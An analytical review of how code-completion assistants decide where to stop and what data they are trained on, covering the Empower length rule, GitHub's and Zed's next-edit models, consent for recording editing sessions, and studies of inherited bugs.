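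Even with a language model standing in for the programmer, calculating the entropy would require averaging over everything she might have typed. Ellis and colleagues replace this average with the negative log-likelihood of the token she did type, −log₂ π̂(next token), which the rule adds up along the recorded text. If the total for a stretch of text is low, she would have had little influence by writing it herself, so the assistant should write it for her. The assistant stops at a point where her next choice has more influence.

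### Where the derivation is weak

The bound in the derivation implies that the person has little influence where the text is predictable, but the converse does not follow, because a token can be hard to predict without mattering. For example, it may be hard to predict whether a programmer will call a variable `total` or `s`, but the program will run identically either way.

The definition Ellis and colleagues use does not distinguish such a choice from an important one. They set the discount factor, which controls how much of the future the measure includes, to zero. On the usual reading, the future text is then just the next state of the document, which contains the token she typed. Knowing that state reveals the token, so the last term is zero and her empowerment equals the entropy of the token. Choosing between two variable names therefore has the same empowerment as choosing between two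 algorithms if the odds are the same. A measure based on the program's output would give the variable name no weight, but it would be much harder to compute.

Replacing the entropy with one value also introduces a bias. Suppose that 85% of programmers take an average without checking for an empty list and 15% check first. The entropy of this decision is 0.61 bits, well above the threshold of 0.32. But the rule uses only the value for the choice the writer made. If she skipped the check, that value is 0.23 bits, so the example can continue past the decision. If she checked, it is 2.7 bits, and the example stops before the decision. The rule therefore leaves the decision to the person only in recordings where the writer made the less common choice.

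Adding up the values can cause the opposite error, because the bound applies to a single token but the rule applies one threshold to the whole stretch. If each token has a probability of 0.95, the total reaches 0.37 bits at the fifth token and the example ends after four, although the fifth is no more of a decision than the others. Some stops therefore mark only the end of a long, fairly predictable passage rather than a decision.

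A probability can also be low because the estimator lacks relevant information. A model trained on public code would treat the name of a company's internal function, such as `report_fault`, as an open choice, although none of the company's employees do. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code often differs in style and difficulty from the contest problems they used, and that it may need a more robust estimator.

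In their experiments, they deliberately give the estimator only the code written so far, not the contest problem the code is meant to solve. If the estimator also had the problem, much of a solution would become predictable, and the training examples would extend through decisions that depend on the problem. Without it, the estimator rates text as predictable only when that text would be likely across many different problems, which suits an assistant that hasn't been told what its user is working on.

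### Learning when to stop

The estimator in these experiments is the assistant itself before training, which limits what training can teach at a threshold of 0.32. If a stretch has a probability above 0.80, every token in it does too, and a token with a probability above 0.50 is always the model's first choice. The training set therefore contains only text that the model would already have produced by continuing the prefix with its most probable tokens.

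The gradient confirms this. For the colon, the line break and `return`, the upward pushes, 1 − *p*, are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.07, which total 0.14. The total for the text cannot exceed 0.22 however long the example is, because 1 − *p* is never greater than −ln *p*, and the text's 0.32 bits equal 0.22 in natural units. After `return`, the untrained model predicts a value and gives almost no probability to stopping, so the push on the stop token is close to 1, and most of what the assistant learns is where to stop.

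(The untrained model can assign somewhat different probabilities when it acts as an assistant, because it then also receives instructions. Ellis and colleagues tell it to retype the user's code exactly and add its suggestion at the end, and an error results if the copy is not exact. Training can improve this copying too.)

The assistant still needs the recorded text to learn how often to stop. Where 85% of programmers skip the check, 85% of the examples continue with the usual code and 15% stop. An assistant that matches these frequencies proposes the usual code 85% of the time and stops the other 15%. It never proposes the check, which plain imitation would have it do 15% of the time. The recordings also correct overconfidence. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.90 but only half of the writers typed it, half of the examples stop before it, and the assistant learns to stop there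 more often than that probability would suggest.

Ellis and colleagues did not compare Empower with an untrained model that ends each suggestion when the suggestion's probability falls below 0.80. This method needs no training or recorded text. If it did as well as Empower, the recordings would be unnecessary at this threshold, except to avoid calculating the probability at run time. The untrained models in the experiments had either no limit on length or a fixed one.

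Limiting the training text to what the model can predict also excludes some text that users would be glad not to type. Empower at 0.32 leaves out the names of a company's internal functions until the estimator has learned them, so the assistant would stop before `report_fault` every time. Ellis and colleagues suggest adapting the estimator to the domain, for instance by first training it on the company's code. The developer would then have to measure probabilities on files left out of that training, since a model that has memorized a file assigns high probability to all of it.

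Predictable text can still be worth completing, because the saving depends on how many characters the user would have typed, and long boilerplate can contain many characters but very little information. However, the assistant cannot learn any code this way that the original model would have assigned a low probability.

### Tests with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues compared the length rules by having assistants help a larger language model solve programming problems. They trained three assistants, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The data were solutions to the 4,138 Codeforces problems, with a fifth of the problems held out for testing, and training made one pass through them. They then used 554 problems from a recent release of LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of contest problems, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers.

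In each of up to 50 rounds, the simulated programmer writes out its reasoning about the assistant's suggestion, accepts or rejects it, and then adds up to 10 tokens of its own. The simulated programmer has access to the problem, but the assistant sees only the code.

Ellis and colleagues ran a second simulation with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the programmer instead of Gemma-3-27B-it, and they also had Llama write new training solutions. The programmer in both simulations worked with assistants trained on its own code, so the second simulation separates the writer of the training code from the judge of the assistants no better than the first.

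On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the account evanellis has collections called "Codeforces-LLM-Generations". Their variants are labeled "shortest", "longest", "random" and "empowerment", which suggests that the group also tried selection rules that the paper does not report.

Each cell below gives three percentages: the pass rate (the share of problems for which the program passed every test), the acceptance rate, and the discounted pass rate. The pass rates have standard errors between 1 and 2 percentage points.

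With Gemma-3-27B-it as the programmer:

| Assistant's training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6 / 67.0 / 15.0 | 17.8 / 63.0 / 15.6 | 17.0 / 65.9 / 14.8 |
| Next 10 tokens | 6.2 / 26.8 / 5.3 | 10.1 / 36.7 / 8.6 | 10.1 / 46.1 / 8.8 |
| Next 20 tokens | 7.0 / 23.1 / 5.7 | 8.6 / 29.9 / 7.2 | 8.8 / 38.1 / 7.7 |
| None, capped at 10 tokens | 6.4 / 64.9 / 5.7 | 9.0 / 58.2 / 8.0 | 6.2 / 53.0 / 5.5 |
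| None | 6.4 / 38.3 / 5.5 | 9.2 / 40.0 / 8.3 | 8.6 / 31.2 / 7.7 |

With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the programmer:

| Assistant's training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 28.2 / 31.7 / 20.8 | 21.8 / 48.8 / 17.6 | 24.9 / 45.9 / 20.1 |
| Next 10 tokens | 10.4 / 25.7 / 7.4 | 15.2 / 29.9 / 11.4 | 16.5 / 29.2 / 12.6 |
| Next 20 tokens | 9.7 / 16.5 / 6.6 | 16.7 / 19.2 / 11.6 | 14.5 / 18.8 / 10.2 |
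| Random, 1 to 30 tokens | 11.2 / 18.4 / 7.5 | 15.6 / 20.1 / 10.9 | 14.5 / 22.6 / 10.6 |
| None, capped at 10 tokens | 15.6 / 53.7 / 12.7 | 19.8 / 59.2 / 16.2 | 17.4 / 59.7 / 14.3 |
| None | 17.0 / 29.7 / 13.4 | 18.3 / 35.1 / 14.3 | 16.1 / 29.9 / 12.7 |

Empower had the highest pass rate and discounted pass rate with every assistant and both programmers. Its smallest lead was with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer, where it solved 21.8% of the problems, compared with 19.8% for the untrained model capped at 10 tokens. That difference is within the margin of error.

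Plain imitation did surprisingly badly. With the Gemma programmer, it was about as good as no training. With the Llama programmer, it was worse than the uncapped untrained model in eight of nine comparisons, and the Llama-3.1-8B assistant dropped from 17.0% to between 9.7% and 11.2%. Length alone doesn't explain this, because the Llama programmer accepted 53.7% of that assistant's suggestions when the assistant was untrained and capped at 10 tokens, but only 25.7% after it was trained to imitate the next 10 tokens. Imitation probably did badly because a fixed window makes the assistant guess at every decision in that window without knowing the problem.

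Making suggestions shorter is not enough to reproduce Empower's result either. Capping the untrained Llama-3.1-8B assistant at 10 tokens raised the Gemma programmer's acceptance rate from 38.3% to 64.9% but left the pass rate at 6.4%. Empower had a similar acceptance rate, 67.0%, but a pass rate of 17.6%. This fits the idea that Empower's advantage comes from stopping in the right places.

Acceptance rate was a poor predictor of how many problems were solved. With the Llama programmer, the capped untrained models had the highest acceptance rate for all three assistants, but Empower solved more problems each time. The instructions probably contribute to this, because they require the programmer model to accept any suggestion that helps without introducing a bug, and never to reject one for being short or minor.

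### How large the gains were

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports that Empower increased the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained by imitation. This average doesn't match the detailed results, in which all 15 possible comparisons between Empower and an imitation-trained assistant show smaller gains in the pass rate, from 31% to 191%. The largest gain is for Llama-3.1-8B with the Llama programmer, compared with imitation of the next 20 tokens.

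| Programmer | Average gain over next 10 tokens | Over next 20 tokens | Over random length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 109% | 117% | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 88% | 98% | 88% |

On average, Empower therefore roughly doubled the pass rate of plain imitation, which is still a large effect. Ellis and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract omits the 192% figure and the simulation but keeps the main results of the user study.

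Even a doubling needs some explanation, because an assistant that completes only obvious code should not make a programmer much better at solving contest problems. One possible explanation is the simulation's rules. The programmer model can't change code once it is in the program, so any wrong suggestion it accepts stays there, whereas a person would delete it. This makes long guesses much more harmful than in a real editor. The programmer model can also add at most 500 tokens of its own in 50 rounds, so a longer solution requires accepted suggestions. Empower's pass rate may therefore be high mainly because it does little damage. Ellis and colleagues do not report how many problems either programmer model solves without an assistant under the same rules, so it is unclear whether any of the assistants helped.

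Most of Empower's lead in discounted pass rate, which is meant to show whether it saves effort, comes from solving more problems. Dividing the discounted pass rate by the pass rate gives the average discount on solved problems. With Gemma as the programmer, this is 0.85 to 0.88 for Empower and 0.86 to 0.90 for the untrained assistants, so a solved problem took about as much reading and typing with either. Empower's extra solutions may be to longer problems, which would hide some saving. With Llama as the programmer, Empower did reduce the effort per solved problem compared with plain imitation.

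### The study with 18 programmers

Ellis and colleagues also tested Empower on people. Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking across a grid with lava on it or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Participants spent up to 25 minutes on the problem without an assistant, then up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

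Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained with Empower, and the other was the model without that training, with suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues chose these two after participants in a pilot study tended to prefer them to the other versions.

| | Empower | Untrained, capped at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 14 of 18 (78%) | 4 of 18 |
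| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 (61%) | 7 of 18 |
| Participants who deleted less of its work, by their own account | 17 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions shown per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The assistants differed most clearly in how much they interrupted. Empower suggested about 9,000 characters per participant and the untrained model about 27,000, estimated by multiplying the number of suggestions by their average length. Participants accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model. Accepting nearly as many suggestions while being shown a third of the text is a good reason to prefer Empower, even if each suggestion had been no better.

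The deletions are harder to interpret. Participants deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, but its suggestions were about half as long. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, participants deleted about 22% of Empower's text and 16% of the untrained model's. Participants still strongly favoured Empower in the survey, perhaps because people notice the amount they delete more than the share of the suggestion they delete.

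The p-values that Ellis and colleagues report for the survey match one-sided tests, which check only whether Empower is better. If participants had chosen at random, the probability of 14 or more of the 18 preferring Empower would be 0.015, the value in the paper. A two-sided test, which also checks whether the untrained model is better, gives 0.031. That is still below the usual 0.05 limit, but with so few people, the share who prefer Empower could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%. The difference in relevance, with a one-sided p-value of 0.24, could easily be chance.

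The reported p-value of 0.0002 for the acceptance rate is close to the result of a one-sided test that treats the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. But they came from only 18 people, and some people accept suggestions much more readily than others, so a test that accounted for this could give a different value.

The threshold also differed from the one in the simulation. Participants used an assistant trained with a threshold of 4, which admits any stretch of text with a probability above 1/16. In the averaging example, the four tokens up to `return 0` total 0.95 bits, so the training text would include the return value and continue with whatever followed. The assistant in the study could therefore learn to make the kind of decision that a threshold of 0.32 leaves to the user. Ellis and colleagues attribute its success to completing "the obvious and no more", but text with a 1 in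 16 chance is hardly obvious. Reading a suggestion can interrupt a person's train of thought, but not a simulated programmer's, so people in the pilot may have found suggestions of two or three tokens too short to be worth reading.

A higher threshold also lets the model learn more from the recorded text. At 0.32, the training set contains only the model's first choices, whereas at 4 it can include tokens to which the model gave a probability as low as 1/16. The total push on the text of one example can reach nearly 2.8 at the higher threshold, compared with 0.22 at the lower one. The assistant that people liked may therefore have learned more from the recordings than the one in the simulation did, although the recordings were of another model's code.

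No participant used an assistant trained by plain imitation, so the study gives no evidence that people prefer Empower's rule to a fixed length. It also can't separate the benefit of stopping in the right places from the benefit of making shorter and fewer suggestions. The untrained model capped at 20 tokens averaged 82 characters per suggestion, so a 10-token cap would probably have produced suggestions about as long as Empower's.

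Participants had also spent up to 25 minutes on the problem before they saw either assistant, so many of them would have known what they wanted to write. At that point, an assistant that finishes predictable code is likely to be most useful, and one that proposes its own approach most annoying. Ellis and colleagues measured preferences, acceptances and deletions, but do not report whether participants finished sooner or passed more test cases with Empower.

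## Which recordings to use: finished documents, editing sessions and settled text

Ellis and colleagues cut all their training examples from finished programs that a model had written in one pass from top to bottom. People seldom write that way. Suppose a second programmer types `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)` directly under `def average(numbers):`, gets an error on an empty list, and goes back to insert the `if not numbers:` check above that line. Her finished file is the same as the first programmer's. If a developer cuts it after the opening line, the continuation is `if not numbers:`, but a recording of her session shows that she first typed the `return` line, with the bug.

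She wrote both versions; the session shows what she was about to type, and the finished file shows what she wanted in the end. The file is the better source for a suggestion, because proposing the check would have spared her the error. But it is a worse source for the prefix, because she also revised the text before the cut. For example, programmers often use a library first and add its `import` line at the top of the file afterward. In training, the model can tell from that line which library the code is about to use, but a user's half-written file doesn't contain it yet.

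A developer can take the prefix of a training example from an editing session and the continuation from a later version of the text.

### What each recording contains

Besides finished documents, developers have used commits, editing sessions and settled text. A commit is a saved set of changes to a code repository, and programmers submit commits for review in a pull request. An editing session is a log of keystrokes or small edits in the order the writer made them. Settled text is a passage as it stands once the user has stopped editing it. The developer stores it with the version that existed when the assistant made a suggestion.

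| | Finished document | Commit or pull request | Editing session | Settled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished text as the writer saw it | no | rarely | yes | yes, at the moment of a suggestion |
| Order of the edits | no | only between commits | yes | no |
| Abandoned attempts | no | rarely | yes | no |
| Mistakes the writer soon corrected | no | rarely | yes | mostly no |
| Moments when no edit was needed | no | almost none | yes | yes, where the passage stays the same |
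| Source | public archives | public and company repositories | people who allow recording | people who allow recording |

A finished document omits much of the writing that went into it. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) logged ten graduate students for four months as they wrote five computer science papers. The log contains 61,504 writing actions, about a quarter of them revisions. According to its word counts, the students deleted about 53 words for every 100 they added. The log covers only the online editor, so it misses outlines and drafts that the students made elsewhere.

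Commits record edits but not the order in which they were made. *EditFlow* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commit with eight edits in four files, which adds a parameter to a function call and then to everything the call depends on. Eight edits can be made in 40,320 orders, but few of these make sense to a programmer. After the call is changed, only two of the seven remaining edits follow naturally, those to the called function's signature and body. When Liu and colleagues replayed the change, the coding tool Claude Code skipped both and proposed an edit further along the chain of dependencies. Another tool, Cursor, proposed undoing an edit the programmer had just made.

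A session log preserves only the order in which the writer happened to work. She could reasonably define a function before or after writing the call to it. Imitation training on her log makes the order she didn't use less probable, just as it made `= count + 1` less probable when the writer had typed `+= 1`.

In an analysis of 50 commits, Liu and colleagues found that 68.81% of the suggestions from Cursor and Claude Code interrupted the programmer's train of thought. They attribute this to training on commits. But only 8.83% of suggestions were technically correct but badly timed, so most of the interruptions came from suggestions with other faults. Their remedy uses a language model to judge which edit should follow which and hides suggestions that come out of order, without any retraining. In their user study, 32 developers finished tasks about 25% faster with this filter. That is stronger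 evidence that timing matters than that training on commits causes the interruptions.

### GitHub's next-edit model

GitHub trained a model on commits and learned their limits as training data. In February 2025 it released next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code near the cursor as well as new text. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) describes how GitHub built the model. The report is GitHub's own, and it doesn't give the size of any dataset or the scores behind its early comparisons.

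The developers began with the company's internal pull requests, since these consist of edits. The resulting model was too cautious. It tended not to edit unfinished code or the line a user was typing, and it often proposed nothing. In practice it did worse than a language model without this training.

GitHub says that pull requests contain only the final state of a change, without the steps in between or the time of each edit. It adds that they omit abandoned edits and half-finished rewrites, and include almost no cases in which the right action is to leave the code alone.

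The shortage of "don't edit" cases doesn't easily explain why the model did too little, because a model that has seldom seen such cases should suggest too much. The missing intermediate states fit the symptoms better. Code in a pull request is usually complete both before and after the change, so the model has hardly ever seen someone finish a half-typed line. GitHub doesn't report tests that separate the four causes.

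The company then recorded editing sessions from staff volunteers. A smaller set of carefully selected edits led to better models than a larger, less selective one. Imitation training on these recordings produced the first model that outperformed the untrained ones, and several later releases built on it.

According to GitHub, imitation can show a model what a good suggestion looks like but not what makes one bad, and it can't use the much larger supply of code for which nobody recorded the next edit. The developers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes edits and a large reasoning model grades them against written criteria, including how easy the change is to read on the screen. The developers revise the criteria whenever they find a new kind of unhelpful edit in the model's output. Low grades teach the model which edits to avoid, and grading doesn't require a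 record of what the programmer did next.

Before each release, GitHub compared the new model with the current one on live traffic. The first three columns below are GitHub's figures. The last column is the product of the first two, which gives the change in accepted suggestions if GitHub's percentages are relative changes.

| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions hidden by users | Accepted suggestions, calculated |
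|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

By May, developers were instead complaining that the model suggested too much, so GitHub added more "no-edit" examples and raised the threshold for showing a suggestion. On this calculation, users then accepted as many suggestions as before while seeing almost a fifth fewer. Nearly thirty candidates failed to beat the May model over the summer. The November model reduced interruptions further, but users accepted slightly fewer suggestions.

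GitHub has since extended the feature from the area around the cursor to the whole file (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026, *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*). In September 2026, the VS Code blog announced a single model for completions, nearby edits and distant edits.

### Independent tests of real editing histories

GitHub changed several properties of its data at once. Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*. Each of their recordings contains the successive versions of a program that a student ran on Pencil Code, a website for learning to program. They trained small language models on the full histories, on the final programs alone, or on artificial histories that built up each final program by appending lines.

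They then gave the models broken programs from students who were not in the training data and let them continue editing. The model trained on real histories reached a program that ran without errors 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 39% to 45% for the one trained on artificial histories. A model trained on more flexible artificial histories, in which lines could be added or deleted anywhere, succeeded only 40% or 41% of the time. Ross and colleagues suggest that the artificial edits treat all lines alike, whereas students make mistakes in some parts of a program far more often than in others.

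The benefit was smaller for the models' final programs. With a one-billion-parameter model and equal amounts of data, training on histories raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with the student's real program, from 0.262 to 0.284 for familiar students and assignments (each score has a standard error of 0.013). Editing histories therefore seem to matter most for an assistant that changes existing text, and much less for one that only continues it. The study's standard for success is also low, since a program only has to run and may still not do what the student wanted.

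*Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* (2026) combines students' successive submissions with the learning environment's responses, so the recording includes what a student was reacting to.

Other experiments tested whether models can learn when to leave text alone. *NES* (2025) describes a next-edit model, separate from GitHub's, that learned from past editing sequences. Imitation training raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy at locating the next edit from 6.6% to 72.6% when the edit was elsewhere, and from 1.9% to 89.4% when the model should have stayed put. Part of the gain may come from learning the required answer format. Reinforcement learning then made the model propose moves more often and slightly lowered its accuracy when no move was needed. The developers kept that version because they thought it suited real programming better.

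Edit data isn't enough if the developer assumes the wrong order of edits. *Next Edit Prediction* (2025) acknowledges that its model assumes people edit from top to bottom, although they often return to earlier code. It also assumes that a pause or a new line means the user wants a related edit, which is not always true.

There is much less evidence for prose, and it is discouraging. Le and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their students' logs and asked it to reproduce single edits. Its output had a character-level similarity of 0.98 to the writers' text, compared with 0.64 for the untrained model. But a single logged edit changes very little, so a model that returned the passage untouched would also score well. They then had both models revise the abstracts of four published papers, 100 times each. The trained model alternated between planning, drafting and revising more like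 people do, but all three human judges preferred the untrained model's text for fluency, coherence and resemblance to human writing. On average, the trained model made the kind of edit it had announced in 16 of 100 steps, compared with 38 for the untrained model.

Imitating the steps of writing did not produce good text, at least with data from ten writers. One possible reason is that many logged edits make sense only as part of a longer change. Deleting half a sentence is sensible if the writer has a better one in mind, but the log contains only the deletion.

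Other researchers use keystroke logs of prose to evaluate writing rather than to train models. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) studies 869 logs of authors editing abstracts, some written by people and some by a model. The logs contain 236,033 edits, or about 270 each.

### Zeta2: users' starting points and a larger model's answers

Zed, which makes the code editor of the same name, also found commits unsatisfactory but chose a different replacement. Its assistant, Zeta, receives the cursor position, the surrounding code and the user's recent edits, and rewrites a short passage to include the edits it predicts. In *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up*, Zed reports that it trained the first version on about 500 hand-picked examples and Zeta2, released in March 2026, on nearly 100,000. As with GitHub, the evidence comes from the company itself.

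For Zeta2, the developers first made training examples from GitHub commits, using a language model to reconstruct a plausible order of edits. Zed wrote in a blog post about the training that the results were "still too clean", without the typos, second thoughts and self-corrections of real work. This is consistent with the weak results Ross and colleagues got from artificial histories. The developers kept the commits for evaluation and switched to recordings from users who had agreed to be recorded. Recording users this way for the earlier model had yielded 250,000 to 300,000 usable requests a week.

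However, Zeta2's training uses only the first half of each recording. The user's code, recent edits and cursor position become the prompt, and a larger model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, writes the answer that Zeta2 learns to reproduce. This is knowledge distillation, in which a small model imitates a large one. The loss is the same as in imitation training on human text, but Zeta2 learns what another model would do from a person's starting point.

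When a user typed the first few characters of a new line, the larger model often mistook them for an error and deleted them, because it tried to tidy the whole passage instead of continuing the user's work. Zed's developers had to rewrite the model's instructions so that it would treat the most recent edit as intentional, and they gave it a more detailed history of the user's edits. Kunkle (2026), who leads this work at Zed, says in the talk *How We Built Zeta2* that the developers also use simple automatic checks to find answers that undo what the user just typed or change code outside the permitted passage, and send those answers to another large model for correction.

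They evaluated Zeta2 on 5,000 examples, mainly by how similar its predictions were to the larger model's answers. When they read the cases that differed most, they found that most of Zeta2's predictions were reasonable alternatives. They therefore compared each prediction with three answers from the larger model instead of one.

Zeta2's acceptance rate was 30% better than the first version's. This doesn't isolate the benefit of the new recordings, because Zed also changed the base model and gave Zeta2 more information about the surrounding code. The new base model accounts for little of the gain, since acceptance differed by only about 1% when Zed trained both base models on the same data. Zed reports that acceptance rose only 0.51% with the later Zeta2.1, but that model answers faster because it writes a third as many tokens.

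### Settled text as a filter

In his talk, Kunkle also describes an experiment that brings the user's own text back into the training. A programmer will eventually write the code she wanted, whether or not she accepts a suggestion. Zed waits until she has left the passage unedited for 10 seconds, then saves it as the settled text, which could serve as a human-written answer to the original prompt.

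It is a noisy answer, as Kunkle acknowledges. The programmer may have changed her mind, or a coding agent may have rewritten the passage, so a suggestion that was reasonable when it appeared can look wrong. The 10-second rule adds more errors, because people also pause to think. *IRIS* (2026), a tool that shows writers the history of their documents, treats a long pause before a burst of typing as planning. If a programmer stopped for 10 seconds to plan the second half of a line, the first half would count as her settled text.

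To filter out noise, Zed gives the original prompt to a model several times and measures how far each prediction is from the settled text. It uses Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, or something similar. If none of the predictions is close, Kunkle treats the settled text as noise. If they are very close, the text was obvious and there is little to learn from it. The most useful examples are in between, where the model almost produced what the user wanted.

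The developers first considered drawing 10 predictions per example from the large model, but 100,000 examples would require a million requests, which is too expensive. They now draw 50 per example from Zeta2 itself, at almost no cost. Drawing more predictions helps find suitable edits that an assistant can produce but rarely does. An edit with a probability of 5% has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 10 predictions, and a 92% chance in 50.

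Kunkle generally trains on the prediction nearest to the settled text rather than on the settled text itself. Suppose the programmer has typed `return` in the averaging function, and the passage settles as:

```
return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)  # km/h
```

One prediction is the same line without the comment, at a distance of 8. Another is `return mean(numbers)`, at a distance of at least 22. Training on the nearer one teaches the assistant the programmer's formula but not the comment about units, which it could not have predicted.

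This procedure resembles reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward, except that a near match can also win. It favours different material from Empower's likelihood threshold, which at its strictest keeps only text to which the model already assigns high probability.

The drawback is that the assistant can learn only from text it sometimes produces. Kunkle hopes to teach it functions newer than its original training data. That can work if the prompt includes the definition of a function such as `report_fault`, because the assistant may then occasionally try the name. If it never tries the name, its closest prediction might be a generic error message, and training on that would reinforce the wrong code.

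Kunkle presented this as work in progress, without results. Comparing training on the nearest prediction with training on the filtered settled text would show how much is lost by discarding the user's exact words.

Companies also use later versions of the text to evaluate their models. Zed is testing a "kept rate", the share of predicted characters that survive into the settled text. GitHub reports in *The road to better completions* that a new completion model increased "accepted and retained characters" by 20%. These measures exclude suggestions that users accept and then delete, which the acceptance rate counts.

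### Consent and the supply of recordings

Unlike a finished document, a session log also contains what the writer took out, such as a password she pasted into the wrong file or a remark she thought better of. Le and colleagues attribute their small number of participants partly to such privacy concerns. Open collections for code are also small. p(doom)'s *crowd-code-dataset-1.0* contains six months of character-level recordings from 25 people.

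It can also be hard to tell who made the edits in a log. The first version of the recorder that produced this dataset missed many edits by coding agents and didn't label the ones it captured. p(doom)'s *crowd-code* describes a second version that distinguishes between edits by the user, agents and other programs, though it still misattributes some.

Companies with popular editors can collect far more, and they ask for permission in different ways. Zed requires users to opt in. According to its documentation, it collects training data only from projects with an open-source licence, and it always skips files the user has excluded and certain files that typically hold passwords and keys. Zed has released the weights of Zeta2 but not the training data, because users agreed to let it train on their data, not publish it.

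In *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* (2026), GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on data from users of its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The data can include the code around the cursor, comments, file names, movements through the repository, suggestions that users accepted or modified, and users' ratings. It combines recorded text with preference feedback, and GitHub did not specify in the announcement how it would use each in training. The company had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and reports that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages.

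The policy excludes business and enterprise customers, and ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* adds that student and teacher accounts are exempt. GitHub also promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning stored code. But if someone uses Copilot in a private repository, the code it processes can become training data. GitHub can therefore train on text from an editing session that it would not take from the finished file.

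Many users objected. Thubron, in *GitHub Copilot will use your data for AI training by default*, counted 117 thumbs-down votes on GitHub's announcement. Sawers (2026), in *GitHub to use Copilot interaction data for training by default*, quotes programmers who called the default a "dark pattern" and asked how it could meet the European standard for consent, which must be freely given and specific. In Europe, GitHub relies on a "legitimate interest" in developing AI rather than on consent, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). This legal basis applies only where people's own rights do not override it. Users can object to this processing and request deletion of their data. Opting out in the settings stops further collection.

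The person typing may also not have the right to let a recording be used for training. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on university code unless they have turned off training and obtained written approval.

Zed's recordings come only from open-source projects, and GitHub's new programme leaves out business accounts. An assistant trained on either would therefore miss much of the code that companies write for internal use, including functions like `report_fault`.

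## Faults the assistant inherits from the writers

Imitation training treats everything in the recordings as correct, however carefully a developer chooses them. Some of the text contains mistakes, such as a bug the writer never noticed. Other text was right when the writer typed it but teaches the assistant something wrong, because she had information the assistant lacks or because nobody asked her for anything she should have refused.

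### Bugs and insecure code

Imitation training makes recorded tokens more probable, whether or not they are correct. It tends to match the frequencies in the recordings, so an assistant trained on enough data should produce a bug about as often as the writers did.

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested whether a code model inherits faults from its training data. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a 1.3-billion-parameter code model, on 4.4 million Python functions from public repositories, each paired with its description. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known fault patterns, flagged 4.98% of these functions. The trained model then wrote 551,641 new functions, and Semgrep flagged 5.85% of them.

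The two rates are similar, but the kinds of fault differ. Maintainability problems made up about a fifth of the issues in the training code and 65% of those in the model's code. Many of the model's were pointless `if` statements or method names without the parentheses needed to call them, which people rarely write. Excluding maintainability, the programmers' code had roughly 5.6 issues per 100 functions and the model's had 4.6. The model therefore reproduced people's faults at about the rate people commit them, and added some of its own. Its rate before fine-tuning was 7.09%, so training on flawed human code still improved the model.

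Improta and colleagues then removed every function that Semgrep had flagged or found to contain a syntax error, and trained the model again. The share of flagged functions in its output fell from 5.85% to 2.16%. The filter removed less than 6% of the training data, and the model solved 50% of the HumanEval tasks instead of 51%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The gain was smaller for the faults that matter most. The counts below are calculated from the totals and percentages that Improta and colleagues report.

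| Type of issue in the model's code | Trained on all functions | Trained on filtered functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |

Semgrep both cleaned the data and graded the results, so the experiment can't detect faults that Semgrep misses. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) tried the same idea with a different checker and a smaller dataset, but it used only five prompts, and most of the code from both of its models was unusable.

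Two other studies tested whether models repeat particular bugs that programmers later fixed. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 such bugs from open-source Java projects. They gave seven models the code above each faulty line and compared the line each model wrote next with the buggy and corrected versions. GPT-4o reproduced the bug exactly in 152 cases and the correction exactly in 151. Across all seven models, completions matched or resembled the correction about as often as they did the bug. Guo and colleagues regard exact copies of old bugs as a sign that the models memorized them, but a model could also arrive at the same bug independently, for the same reason the programmer did.

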